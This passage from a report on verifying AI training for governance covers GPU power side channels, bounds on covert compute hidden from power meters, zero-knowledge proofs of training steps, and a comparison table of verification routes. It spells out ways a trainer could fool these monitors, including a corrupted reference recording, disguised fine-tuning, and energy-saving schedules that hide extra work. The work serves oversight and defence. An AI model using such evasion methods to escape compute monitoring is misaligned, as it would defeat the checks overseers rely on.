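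*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), by Gargiulo and Kulp, describes an earlier system that instead learned from labelled examples of training. According to Kimpson, the system reached 97% accuracy on types of model it hadn't seen. Detection fell to 48–88% for one disguised form of fine-tuning, but adding a second test that looks for each optimizer update raised it to at least 98%. Kimpson's recordings don't include that disguise.

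The greatest danger for Kimpson's method is a corrupt reference recording. The verifier has to record the declared work on the trainer's own GPU, and the trainer could secretly run training at the same time. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one of the disguised runs completely. Tests on declared work and ordinary training wouldn't have exposed the failure, because the monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work and still flagged over 99% of ordinary training. Inspectors therefore have to make sure no training runs during the recording, and then test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

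The method distinguishes kinds of workload but doesn't identify drivers or compilers. Kimpson didn't test whether a software update would set off an alarm. The method works best on GPUs that are supposed to be doing something other than training. When training made up 7% of the examples of permitted work, the monitor flagged no part of a separate fine-tuning run. On a cluster whose declared work is training, it would probably miss a second training job of the same kind.

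#### How much computation power use can hide

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* how much extra computation a trainer could hide from a power meter. Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the trainer controls. The trainer can therefore run the declared work using less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

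The hidden work also has to fit into the machine's free time. If the declared work fills a fraction *h* of the machine's capacity and the hidden work uses a number format that is *γ* times as fast, the hidden work can't exceed

*γ* × (1 − *h*)

of the declared capacity. An A100's top speed for 8-bit integers is twice that for 16-bit numbers. If the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and fills half the capacity, the other half has room for 2 × 0.5 = 1, or as many operations as the whole machine could do in 16 bits.

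Based on measurements of A100s, the team calculates that a power meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the declared capacity. They also found a schedule that hides 0.41 times the declared capacity. Under the strictest restrictions they considered, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the limit on hidden work falls to 0.059 times the declared capacity. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that equals the full output of 590 GPUs. The calculation assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter can't confirm.

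### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A trainer could use one to prove that a training step was correct without handing over the weights, data or code, even to a trusted cluster. Earlier zero-knowledge systems convert a model's numbers to a format with exact addition, so they prove a different computation from the one the GPU performed.

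Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, propose proving the floating-point arithmetic itself:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of a training step.
2. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six arrays of numbers in each layer at every step. Network taps hash the messages between servers.
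3. The auditor chooses a step and the results to check. The trainer reruns the relevant computation from stored weights.
4. A proof program checks that the rerun's numbers match the published roots and recalculates a random sample of the results. The final proof takes up about 200 kilobytes.

For a matrix multiplication, the program recalculates 4,605 of the output numbers. If at least 1% of the outputs are wrong, the chance of missing all the errors is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. If only 0.01% are wrong, that chance is about 63%.

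The auditor would learn little about the model beyond its number of layers and approximate size. The taps are meant to prevent the trainer from committing to a consistent record of a run that never took place.

#### What the proof would say about the chip

The paper's arithmetic doesn't yet match that of a real tensor core. It adds products one at a time and rounds each sum to the nearest value, unlike the H100s that Badash and colleagues tested. An honest H100 run would therefore probably fail the check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that each type of GPU needs its own arithmetic specification, and they list a general method for producing such specifications among 13 open problems.

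The specification would also have to describe how the trainer's kernels divide long sums. Outsiders can work out both sets of rules by testing, as described earlier, so the verifier wouldn't need to trust the chip maker's documentation. A valid proof would show that the sampled results followed the declared arithmetic. Like a matching replay, it wouldn't identify the individual chip, its firmware or its driver.

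#### What it needs and what exists

The strongest version of the design needs network taps that the auditor owns and that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second. Commercial taps exist, but building an open, formally verified one is another unsolved problem. A weaker version uses network cards that attest to their own firmware, which again requires trusting a vendor. Neither version covers traffic between GPUs in the same server.

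The team has so far measured some of the performance lost by training this way. Making a 7-billion-parameter model's training deterministic on eight H100s slowed it by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with 8,192. This supports DeepSeek's report that deterministic kernels needn't be slow. The tests didn't split individual layers between GPUs, which large developers often do. In separate tests of the all-reduce that such splitting requires, the deterministic settings reduced bandwidth by 64 to 89%.

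The team estimates that proving one full training step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps, they suggest a mix of checks that proves only ten steps in full and would cost an estimated $326,000, or about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Proving 1% of the steps in full would cost about $14 million.

Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a complete backward pass for a language model in native floating point, even at a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing one their highest-risk milestone and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol, so the "is possible" in their title is premature. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. An honest trainer would sometimes fail verification, because silent data corruption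 can leave a published root that no correct rerun will match.

They estimate that a deployable prototype would take about three years, compared with six to ten for purpose-built verification chips. The second estimate is much longer than Scher and Thiergart's, partly because it includes certification and installation across clusters, and partly because Scher and Thiergart assume an emergency effort.

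### Comparing the routes

| Route | What the verifier has to trust | What the verifier learns | Evidence about hardware and toolchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor attestation | The chip maker's keys and firmware | Versions, digests and chip identifiers | Exact versions of what the hardware measures |
| Snapshots taken by firmware | Whoever writes and signs the firmware | Hashes of the weights | The compiled code, if the firmware logs it |
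| Replay on a shared cluster | The cluster's chips, software and guards | Hashes, and whether the replay passed | Whether the declared environment reproduces the result |
| Supply current | Its own probe and an honest reference recording | How the current changes over time | None about software versions |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system, the arithmetic specification and the network tap | The number of layers and approximate size of the model | Whether sampled results follow the declared arithmetic |

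Electric current measurements may reveal more than the table indicates. Kimpson and colleagues cite research that worked out a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic field, so a trainer might object to a fast current probe as well.

If the verifier rejects the chip maker's keys and firmware, none of these methods can confirm the driver version or firmware digest in the manifest. A replay can show that the declared software produces the recorded result, but other software might produce the same bits. The engineers who installed the software know what was on the machines, and Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. Interviews and whistleblower channels need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a deception and how loyal those people are.
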